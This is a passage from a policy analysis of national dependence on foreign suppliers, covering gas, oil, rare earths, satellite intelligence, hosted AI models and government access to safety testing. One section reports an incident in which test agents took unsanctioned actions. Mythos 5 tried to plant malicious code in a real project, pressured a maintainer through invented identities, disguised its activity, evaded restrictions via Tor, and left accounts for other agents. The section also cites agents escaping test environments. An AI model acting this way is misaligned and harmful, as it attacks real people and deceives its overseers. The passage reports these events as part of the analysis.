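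Two weeks into the war, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) forecast in *What if?* that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would cut German output by 0.5 to 3 per cent in the short run, compared with a fall of 4.5 per cent in the pandemic year of 2020. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. In an economy of about 3.6 trillion euros, the forecasts ranged from 18 billion to over 400 billion euros. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on the economists' models.

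The government kept buying the gas. Many observers also thought it took a softer line on sanctions and support for Ukraine, partly for fear of a cut-off (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann 2023, *The Power of Substitution*). Russia thus seems to have gained something from a threat it had not yet carried out, because Berlin's estimate of H was too high.

Russia then carried it out. At the end of March President Putin demanded payment in roubles, and Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. Several large buyers elsewhere accepted a workaround in which a Russian bank converted their euros. In June Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity. It later reduced the flow to 20 per cent, and stopped it on 31 August. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later.

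German output still grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Nobody can observe how the economy would have done with Russian gas, so these figures don't measure the loss directly. But a 12 per cent loss would imply that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent, which is absurd. Moll and Schularick had worked on the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work, though they used public statistics.

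Germans used about 20 per cent less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Production in chemicals, glass and similar industries fell by up to a fifth, but their customers bought the same goods abroad, and total industrial output fell only slightly.

The mathematics explains why the pessimists were so far out. A standard formula for an economy that uses gas alongside everything else is

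output = (a × g^((s − 1)/s) + 1 − a)^(s/(s − 1))

Output and the gas supply g are fractions of their normal levels, and a is the share of gas in total costs. The *elasticity of substitution*, s, measures how easily users can replace gas with something else. If s is zero, losing 20 per cent of the gas means losing 20 per cent of output. If s is only 0.05, Moll and colleagues calculate a loss of 2.7 per cent, which is what the formula gives when gas makes up 1 per cent of costs. Gas is such a small part of the economy that if a few users switch, they leave enough for those who can't.

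By the same formula, output would have fallen by 36 per cent if Germany had been left with half its normal supply and no other sellers. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because people would have found more substitutes as the months went by, but the size of the shortfall matters a great deal. Germany had bought more than half its gas from Russia but was only about a fifth short, because it could buy from others, including American liquefied gas that arrived through Dutch terminals. Europe outbid two poorer buyers, Pakistan and Bangladesh, for tanker cargoes of gas, and both had power cuts.

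Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13 per cent of the gas savings in 2022 to mild temperatures. Germany also had bad luck that year, when French nuclear reactors broke down and a fire closed a large American gas terminal. Storage mattered more than the weather, but Germany could have managed with less of it. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours from Russia between April and August and had 160 left in storage after the winter. Without those imports, its stores would still have been about a quarter full.

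Government policy helped too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that such forecasts assume price signals still reach buyers. If a government had held gas at its old price, few people would have turned down the heating.

Cutting off the gas did not get Russia what it wanted. Germany sent Ukraine a modern air-defence system that October and agreed in January 2023 to send tanks, and the European Union kept adding sanctions. Gazprom, which had lost its best market, reported a loss of 629 billion roubles for 2023, its first annual loss in more than two decades. Russia's leverage came from the threat to stop the gas, and it lost most of that leverage by carrying out the threat. Moll and colleagues call Germany's failure to impose sanctions sooner a "major missed opportunity".

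A government that depends on foreign AI could make Berlin's mistake more easily, because almost nobody has measured how much damage a cut-off would do. Unless a ministry has rehearsed its fallback and so has its own estimate of H, it will have to guess during a crisis, with advice from the companies that have the most to lose.

### Oil in 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries for supporting Israel in that month's war. The oil price roughly quadrupled within months. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) cites a historian's observation that Western governments felt their own sovereignty was under threat.

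The producers demanded that Israel leave the land it had occupied in 1967. The European Community and Japan issued statements more sympathetic to the Arab side. Israel pulled back a short way in Sinai but kept most of the land, and the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974.

The embargo on particular countries worked poorly because oil companies sent them oil from elsewhere, spreading the shortage across other countries too. An AI embargo would be harder to get around. A company that hosts a model can identify customers by their accounts, so it can refuse one country while serving its neighbour. The neighbour could pass on some answers, but it would risk losing its own access.

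### Chinese magnets in 2025

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Just Security. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and disk drives. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. In May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week.

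Manufacturers had enough stock for weeks or a few months, but building refineries and magnet plants takes years. Restricting rare earths also cost China little, because they are a tiny part of its exports. China's demands were modest, mainly that Washington reverse decisions that were only weeks or months old.

China got part of what it wanted. In June American negotiators agreed to lift new restrictions on chip-design software in exchange for Chinese export licences. Lutnick said the July decision to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China was also part of the magnet deal, though Nvidia had lobbied hard for that decision, so the magnets were probably not the only reason. In October China announced much wider controls and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended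 a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

This is the strongest recent case of supply pressure on a great power. If Lutnick was right, a shortage of magnets helped change American policy on who could buy AI chips.

### American intelligence for Ukraine

Ukraine's position in March 2025 was much weaker. After a public quarrel between Trump and President Zelenskyy at the White House on 28 February, the United States halted arms deliveries. Within two days of the halt, it also paused intelligence sharing. PBS News' *What to know about Trump's halt on military aid to Ukraine* (2025) described the arms halt as pressure on Kyiv to accept a peace agreement.

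Stockpiled shells can last for weeks after a supplier stops deliveries, but a satellite image is of little use a day later. Defense One (2025) reported that Ukraine had lost targeting data for its HIMARS rocket launchers, and quoted an analyst who warned that it might no longer learn in real time when Russian bombers, missiles and drones took off. According to Good Morning America, a Ukrainian official told ABC News that the Pentagon's intelligence agency had stopped sending satellite imagery. 112.ua's *Maxar Company Confirms Shutdown of Access to Its Satellite Images for Ukraine* reports that the American company had also suspended Ukraine's access to its commercial images at the US government's request.

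American officials said they had paused only support for attacks and would not withhold information that helped Ukraine defend itself, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *US officials say offensive aid to Ukraine cut, but defensive one continues*. Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian troops rely on, kept working. The pause may have begun earlier than Washington admitted, since a Ukrainian officer cited by Meduza (2025) said the HIMARS data had stopped before the quarrel.

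On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, on condition that Russia did the same, and Washington restored aid and intelligence that day. The White House had also wanted an agreement on Ukrainian minerals, which Kyiv signed at the end of April. But Zelenskyy had already travelled to Washington in February to sign one, so the pause can't have done much to secure it. Ukraine's real concession was agreeing to the ceasefire, and it gave up little by doing so because Russia didn't accept.

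The pause did more harm to Ukraine. One Ukrainian officer estimated that it led to hundreds of deaths, according to Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*. The toll is hard to measure because Russia was already gaining ground in the Kursk region when the pause began.

Eight months later Washington tried again with a much larger demand. Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025) reported that it threatened to suspend aid unless Ukraine accepted a peace framework by Thanksgiving. The first version required Ukraine to give up land in the Donetsk region that its army still held. Ukraine depended on American intelligence about as much as it had in March, and Europe could replace some weapons but not the satellites. Still, Kyiv negotiated changes, the deadline passed, and the intelligence kept coming. The supplier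 and the target were the same in both cases, and the big difference was C, the cost of giving in.

### A slower satellite link

The most recent case, from October 2026, is still in dispute. On the night of 13 October, Ukrainian terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection on fast-moving vehicles and drones. By 15 October they worked again, but only at speeds of up to 160 kilometres an hour. The Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities fly at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor that relied on the link could not have caught one.

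Reuters reported, citing two American officials and a Western one, that an order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) adds that Washington was reportedly pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and privately threatening to withhold warnings of missile launches. The White House blamed a "technical malfunction", and a senior official said Trump had never made such a request.

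Accounts also conflict on whether the United States kept sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Raufoglu's *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* reports that Zelenskyy said Ukraine's partners gave no warning before a new wave of strikes on Kyiv, while Trump said sharing continued. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied any pause, according to Euronews' *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine* (2026).

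If Reuters' sources are right, someone in Washington found a form of pressure that harms the supplier less than a complete cutoff. Slowing a connection hurts the target, does the supplier almost no harm, and is easy to deny. An AI host could do the same by adding delays or quietly sending one country's requests to a weaker model, and the customer might need weeks to prove it.

### What separates success from failure

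| Case | How soon a cut would hurt | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil, 1973–74 | Weeks | Israeli withdrawal from occupied land | Sympathetic statements, small pullback |
| Russian gas, before the cut | Months | Less support for Ukraine | Some caution in Berlin |
| Russian gas, after the cut | Months | Less support for Ukraine | More arms and sanctions |
| Chinese rare earths, 2025 | Weeks to months | Lower tariffs, looser technology controls | Partial American concessions |
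| American intelligence, March 2025 | Hours | Accept a ceasefire proposal | Kyiv accepted within a week |
| American aid, November 2025 | Hours, for intelligence | Peace terms that included land | Kyiv negotiated, deadline lapsed |

Buffer time explains much of this. Germany had a summer to find other gas, while Ukraine had no stock of warnings to use. A short buffer is more dangerous in war, because the target may lose territory or people before it can find another supplier.

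A short buffer wasn't enough in November 2025, however, because the demand also has to be small enough for the target to accept. Washington got a conditional promise from Kyiv in a week, but a similar threat did not get Kyiv to give up land. China asked for recent measures to be reversed and got part of what it asked for.

Six rows are too few to answer the question, and they probably make leverage look weaker than it is. The cut-offs that make the news happened because somebody refused a demand. If a government gives in to a quiet warning from an ambassador, there is no cut-off to study.

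Among the forms of AI dependence, reliance on hosted models is most like reliance on satellite intelligence, because a country has almost no buffer time if the supplier cuts off access. A supplier would therefore have the most leverage when making a modest demand of a country at war that relied on its hosted model.

### Why Europe built Galileo

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, so ordinary receivers could be wrong by up to 100 metres. After that Europe faced no threat or demand, and a hostile cut-off by its main ally was very unlikely. European governments still approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002 and spent more than ten billion euros on it.

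European governments could not change p, the chance that a future American president would cut off their access to GPS, but they could reduce H, the harm a cutoff would do, by building Galileo. That harm was growing every year as aircraft, phone networks and banks came to rely on satellite signals. They had to start before any threat was made, because Galileo offered its first services only in December 2016, more than fourteen years after the decision to build it.

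Promises from Washington would not have changed this calculation much. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such promises are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI because private companies own the models and owe duties to shareholders, creditors and their home government. If Anthropic promised a European ministry continuous service, that promise would not bind the US Commerce Department.

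A supplier's leverage also weakens as the dependent state builds an alternative, though it can stay strong in the short run. Ukraine is in talks about European replacements for Starlink and American air defences, according to Euronews. These will take years, and until then Ukraine is about as exposed as before.

### Was June 2026 a warning or a mistake?

The June order against Anthropic's models showed the first premise to be true: Washington can cut off a hosted model within hours. People disagree about what else it showed. In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), the Green politician Sergey Lagodinsky wrote that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

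Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, published by the think tank CEPA, thinks these fears are overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had available. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so in less self-destructive ways than ordering America's most profitable companies to shut off their services. He also notes that Washington relaxed its chip controls on China in 2025 for fear of handing the market to Huawei, which suggests that officials do worry about driving customers away.

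Woodward and Rogoyski accept part of this, since American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and a broad cut-off is unattractive to them. But the June order overrode that interest. They reject the objection that June was an aberration, arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and they point to the approval powers that Washington acquired over customer lists soon afterwards. They also think that restoring access selectively is itself a form of pressure. For example, a government could get its models back sooner by agreeing to limit its dealings with China.

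Reiners is right that the June order was not coercion, because it demanded nothing of Paris, Ottawa or any other foreign government. He is also right that cutting off the whole European Union would be extremely expensive for the United States, but cutting off a small country would cost far less. To use invented figures, suppose an AI company earns 40 billion dollars a year and one small country provides half a per cent of that. Cutting the country off for a month would cost the company about 17 million dollars in lost sales, plus whatever it lost as other customers became wary of relying on it.

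The Starshield trouble began the night Reiners' article was published, and it supports both sides. If the reports are true, the White House was willing to use a private company's service against a partner at war, as Woodward and Rogoyski would expect. It also used satellites rather than AI, and slowed the service instead of shutting it down, which fits Reiners' view that Washington has better ways to apply pressure.

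The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reiners himself writes that Washington wants loyalty from its allies while reserving the right to use its dominance "when convenient", and he wants it to guarantee them access. Woodward and Rogoyski ask for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. So far Europe has none of this. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica agreement, an American initiative on AI supply chains. His first request was guaranteed access, and he did not get it.

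On this evidence, the United States looks unlikely to cut off AI completely to coerce a large group of allies. A partial cut-off aimed at a single country in a dispute with Washington seems much more plausible, and China could do the same to a country that relied on models hosted by Chinese companies.

### When pressure becomes catastrophic

Most AI leverage would win commercial or diplomatic concessions. For example, a country might drop a digital tax or choose an American telecoms supplier over a Chinese one. Its government would resent making these concessions, but they would not cause deaths.

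The danger is greater when the system a supplier threatens to cut off protects people from attack. If a country uses a foreign-hosted model to spot incoming missiles, its cities lose their warning system within minutes of a cut-off, and a supplier would have most reason to threaten one during a war. The Ukrainian officer's estimate of hundreds of deaths was for a pause of about a week. At that rate, a pause of several months would have killed thousands.

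The most serious case is nuclear deterrence, which depends on an enemy's belief that a country could strike back after an attack. Britain relies on American-made Trident missiles, and an independent commission estimated in 2014 that Britain's nuclear force would probably last months, not years, if Washington withdrew all cooperation, which would leave time for diplomacy. A state that used a foreign AI service to read its early-warning data would not have that time if the service stopped during a crisis. Its commanders could not tell a technical fault from the start of an attack, and they might decide to launch before they lost the chance. The supplier could cause this unintentionally, since it might not know how its customer used the model.

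A supplier's leverage over war decisions can also prevent a catastrophe. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to enable Starlink near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet because he feared that Russia would escalate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. According to Fortune (2026), he was still restricting its use inside Russia in August 2026, when Zelenskyy asked Trump to help change that. Even if Musk's caution was sensible, it may be alarming that a company owner can decide how far a country may go in defending itself, and a supplier with worse judgement would have the same power.

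Pressure from a supplier can also push a state into war. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil, stopped selling it and demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders found the demand unacceptable, and with reserves for less than two years, every month they waited left them less oil to fight with. Four months after the embargo they attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war, since Japan was already expanding, but it clearly affected the timing. Reserves don't always calm a crisis, because a target with no acceptable way to replace them has to act before they run out.

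A ban on AI chips could have a similar effect on a nuclear-armed state. In the earlier example, a country that lost access to new chips kept only 16 per cent of its relative position after two years. If its leaders believed that military power depended on AI, they might prefer a confrontation now to a weaker position later, and the chip factories in Taiwan would be an obvious target. A supplier can lower that risk by demanding something the state could accept and making clear that supply will resume if it complies.

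## Losing the ability to test, stop and be warned

A government can lose its safety oversight (question 5 in the test) without losing any service. If the developer of a powerful foreign model stops letting British scientists test it, Britain knows less about what its enemies, or the model itself, might soon be able to do.

### Five powers

Safety oversight consists of five separate powers, and a government can lose some of them while keeping others:

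- testing a model's dangerous abilities before its release;
- inspecting what a model does once people are using it;
- stopping a system that is causing harm;
- being warned when a developer or another government finds a danger;
- investigating an incident afterwards.

| Power | Model hosted abroad | Weights held at home | Run at home, but updated by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Only if the developer and its government agree | No, but unlimited testing once the weights are out | As for hosted models, plus time to test if it can hold updates back |
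| Inspecting in use | Only what the host chooses to show | Yes, on its own machines | Yes, until an update changes the model |
| Stopping | Can block access at home, but can't stop the model | Its own copies only | Its own copies only |
| Being warned | Depends on the host, which sees the most | Depends on its own logs | Depends on the supplier |
| Investigating | Needs the host's records | Yes, and it can rerun the same model | Yes, if it kept the old version |

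Holding the weights looks best in the table because the table covers only the state's own use. A government that runs Kimi K3 in its tax office can inspect and stop that copy, but neither it nor Moonshot has any control over a criminal's copy in another country. With a hosted model, the foreign host can at least close the criminal's account.

### Forty days without a first look

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that leading developers have let AISI test their models before release, and that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

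On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, although similar American organisations had received access. British officials worried about a protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office publicly pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release.

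On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

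A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The second reason has nothing to do with safety. The first makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since American agencies could fix the flaws it found before anyone else had the model. But AISI is a small group of government testers, so giving it the model, unlike selling the model to the public, would endanger American systems only if the model leaked or AISI lost control of it.

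The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That seems odd, since AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra, but American agencies may have finished with that model in time. The White House had asked to go first. A British tester loses nothing by going second if the gap is a few days and the model isn't released until both have tested it, but Mythos 5.1 was released before both had done so.

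On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access (cited by Reuters in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for this behind the scenes, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

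The press usually reports that the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s. It lasted 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. During that time AISI could have tested Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer, with the safety filters on, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

American agencies presumably tested these models, but Britain had little basis for judging how well, because the American testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. For those weeks, the answer to question 5 was yes for Britain. No disaster followed, but Washington had ended Britain's ability to test the models simply by asking, without a law, a court or even a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

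### What AISI can and cannot compel

AISI could do nothing about this, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. AISI also can't delay a release or fine anyone. It can test a model with the filters off if the developer cooperates, and it can test open-weight models without asking.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That might have worked for Opus 5.5, though Anthropic could have responded by delaying its British release. It would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling in Britain.

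The government has chosen a smaller step. According to Butcher, Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the duties of critical infrastructure companies to report AI-related breaches. A British water company would have to report an attack to the government afterwards, but the change would not require an American developer that saw the attack being prepared to warn the government. The US government is better placed here as well, because Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

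Britain has some influence that doesn't depend on law. AISI publishes a free testing tool, Inspect, which several other national institutes use, including the American one. If two institutes run the same tests, they can exchange results without exchanging models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest AISI should build on work like this because it can no longer take early access for granted.

### What the European Union can demand

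The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with or without outside experts. For that evaluation it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

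The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, a month before Mythos 5.1 came out. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 1.2 billion dollars for a company with a turnover of 40 billion.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, compares these powers with President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers voluntarily give the US government early access to new models. The EU's rules are public, but the American order applies to models above a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers. RUSI says government requests for access are neither new nor necessarily illegitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy.

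However, the EU's powers have a large gap because they cover only models on the EU market. They do not cover a model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations. Washington showed in June that it can take a model off the European market within hours, which would also put the model beyond the Commission's reach. If a model were on sale in Europe and Washington forbade Anthropic to show it to the Commission, the company would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. It would probably pay the fine, and the Commission would still be unable to test the model.

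Legal powers may also make companies less willing to cooperate. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give access to the Commission's AI Office because it is a regulator. AISI may have seen more unreleased models because it can't punish anyone. A British law that compelled access could reduce the goodwill that has let AISI see models weeks before release.

The Act also doesn't help European agencies get a model for defence, so it could not bring back the offer of Mythos that the EU lost in June. The Commission can inspect a model to check whether its developer obeys the law, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has no right under the Act to use one to look for flaws in European networks.

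### Who heard first about the weak cryptography

Testing a model before release may not uncover a danger that its developer has found but not disclosed. If it doesn't, other governments depend on someone telling them.

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the mathematics protecting the internet is weak. In a joint statement, the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026).

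Everyone else found out over six days, and in a confusing order:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic published unrelated research on a theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption |
| 2 December | Three US bodies said that American companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, separately called the findings "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information |
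| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and had nothing to do with Anthropic's paper |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said that the findings were theirs |

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The prime minister's office said it agreed with the NSA's assessment and that the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

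Britain did get a warning, but outsiders can't work out how long Washington had known by then, because, according to a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief, the companies will not publish exact dates for their discoveries. A government without classified channels to the NSA had to start from two American notices that seemed to disagree. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, advised organisations to upgrade their encryption whichever notice was right.

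This kind of secrecy does less harm than it might, as that advice shows. The companies say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses, so an ally can move to them without knowing which older algorithm is weak. There is a good case for keeping the details secret for a while, because publishing them now would help attackers before most defenders had moved.

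The missing details still matter for deciding what to do first. A ministry with thousands of old systems can't replace the encryption in all of them at once. If it knew which algorithm was weak, it could start with the systems that use it. Without that information, it has to guess or treat every system as equally urgent. The NCSC has advised urgent action, but its 2025 timetable gives organisations until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, had planned to take several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They have far fewer old machines than a government does, but their hurry is still worrying because they know more about the weakness.

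Two companies found these weaknesses independently within months, so a third laboratory, perhaps in a hostile country, could find them too. Anthropic notes that American laboratories are not the only ones. An ally that is warned late therefore loses part of a head start that may already be short. Spies and criminals can also record encrypted messages today and read them later, so a fast upgrade can't undo all the harm from a late warning.

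### The case against more testers

American officials could reply that each additional tester creates another place from which a dangerous model could get loose. The best evidence for this claim comes from AISI.

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber filters switched off and the open internet available, as had been common practice. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

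In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project to solve its exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, but AISI admits the margin was narrow in several cases.

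The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the tests live. Some agents had also received wrong instructions that made the exercise seem impossible to complete within its limits.

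This is a serious point against AISI, but American testers had trouble too. IT Pro notes that Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had left their test environments and breached other organisations. Keeping a model inside the United States would not have prevented those breaches, and it does not protect the weights from theft. Butcher recounts that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the *Guardian* that the AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

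The incident also produced knowledge that others needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from companies other than Anthropic behaved similarly. AISI (2026) says it has since done extensive work on the security, isolation and monitoring of its tests.

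How many testers there should be depends on two quantities that change at different speeds. Suppose that each institute has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a new model. (Both figures are invented.)

| Independent testers | Chance that all of them miss the flaw | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
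| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 20% |

The second tester cuts the chance of a miss by 25 percentage points and adds about two points of accident risk. The eleventh adds nearly as much accident risk but cuts the chance of a miss by less than a tenth of a point. Eleven is a realistic number, since ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI. Institutes that use the same tool will tend to miss the same flaws, so later testers reduce the chance of a miss by even less than the table shows.

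The objection is therefore a good reason not to send every new model to eleven governments, but it doesn't justify leaving the United States as the only tester. Two or three well-protected institutes could test for the rest and share their results. Countries that only received results would still depend on others, but not on a single government.

### A water company on a Saturday night

The five powers matter most when something has already gone wrong. Suppose an AI agent starts closing valves at a Portuguese water company at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The agent runs on an American hosting company's servers, and a customer in a third country assigned its task. The Portuguese government can respond in steps, but it controls fewer of the later ones.

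1. Portugal can notice the attack by itself, but its engineers see only commands to the valves. They can't tell an agent from a human intruder, or know whether it will try again. AISI took three days to notice agents on its own machines.
2. It can cut the company's control network off from the internet and send crews to work the valves by hand. This needs nobody's permission and is the most reliable thing it can do.
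3. It can block the addresses that the commands come from. This may not last, because a capable agent will look for another way in. Mythos 5 used Tor in July to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site where it tried to plant its code.
4. It can try to find out where the agent runs. If the agent hides behind Tor, Portugal has to ask every large AI company to search its own records. The host might already have noticed the agent, as Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign in 2025, but it might tell Washington before it tells Lisbon.
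5. It can ask the host to stop the agent, and a responsible company would probably agree at once. It can't order an American company to do so. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime that both countries have joined, provides contact points that answer day and night and lets Portugal ask for data to be preserved. It doesn't let Portuguese police shut down a program in Virginia.
6. It can ask the US government to order a stop. Washington can do that quickly, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. Officials may have other priorities, especially if the same agent is attacking American companies or if they want to watch it for a while.
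7. It can go to the European Commission, which may restrict or recall the model in the EU. This takes much longer than a weekend. It also does nothing about an agent that someone outside the EU has aimed at Portugal.
8. Afterwards it can investigate, with only half of the evidence. AISI could list all 19 actions in July because it held complete records of the 122 runs. Portugal would have the company's logs but would need the host for the agent's instructions and reasoning. If the supplier had replaced the model in the meantime, even a rerun might not show the same behaviour.

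Portugal should still receive some information under European law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The voluntary code that accompanies it gives them two days to report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Such a report helps an investigation but comes too late for the engineers on Saturday night.

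How much harm the attack does depends mostly on the second step. Suppose the town's reservoirs hold 18 hours of drinking water, and stopping the agent through the host takes 48 hours because Portugal first has to find the host. If crews can take over the valves in six hours, the town never runs out of water. If nobody remembers how to work the valves by hand, the town goes without drinking water for 30 hours. These figures are invented, but they show that Portugal can make up for some of its missing powers with practice at home.

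If the agent attacked every water company in the country at once, practice would not be enough because there would be too few crews. Portugal would need the host or Washington to stop the agent at its source. The dependence becomes catastrophic in that case, and an agreement signed beforehand would help. The host could promise to suspend an agent for 24 hours whenever a named Portuguese authority asked, and to keep its records. Some customer would lose a day's work in a false alarm.

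Such an agreement works only if there is a host to sign it. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on his own machines, no developer could see the agent or close his account. Portugal would have to find the machines and then persuade the country where they were to send the police.

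## Would more independence make catastrophe less likely?

If the man attacking Portugal's water companies had used a hosted model, its American host could have closed his account. If he ran downloaded weights on his own machines, nobody could stop him from a distance. A world of independent AI users might therefore be more dangerous than the dependent one we have. The case for that view has four parts:

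1. National programmes add developers of leading models, and more developers means a faster and more careless race.
2. A government that can withdraw a model can also recall a dangerous one.
3. Because so few companies make advanced chips, governments could use the supply to enforce limits on AI development.
4. Countries that depend on each other have more to lose from a war.

Any of these could be right on its own, so an answer to one leaves the others standing.

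### More developers, a faster race

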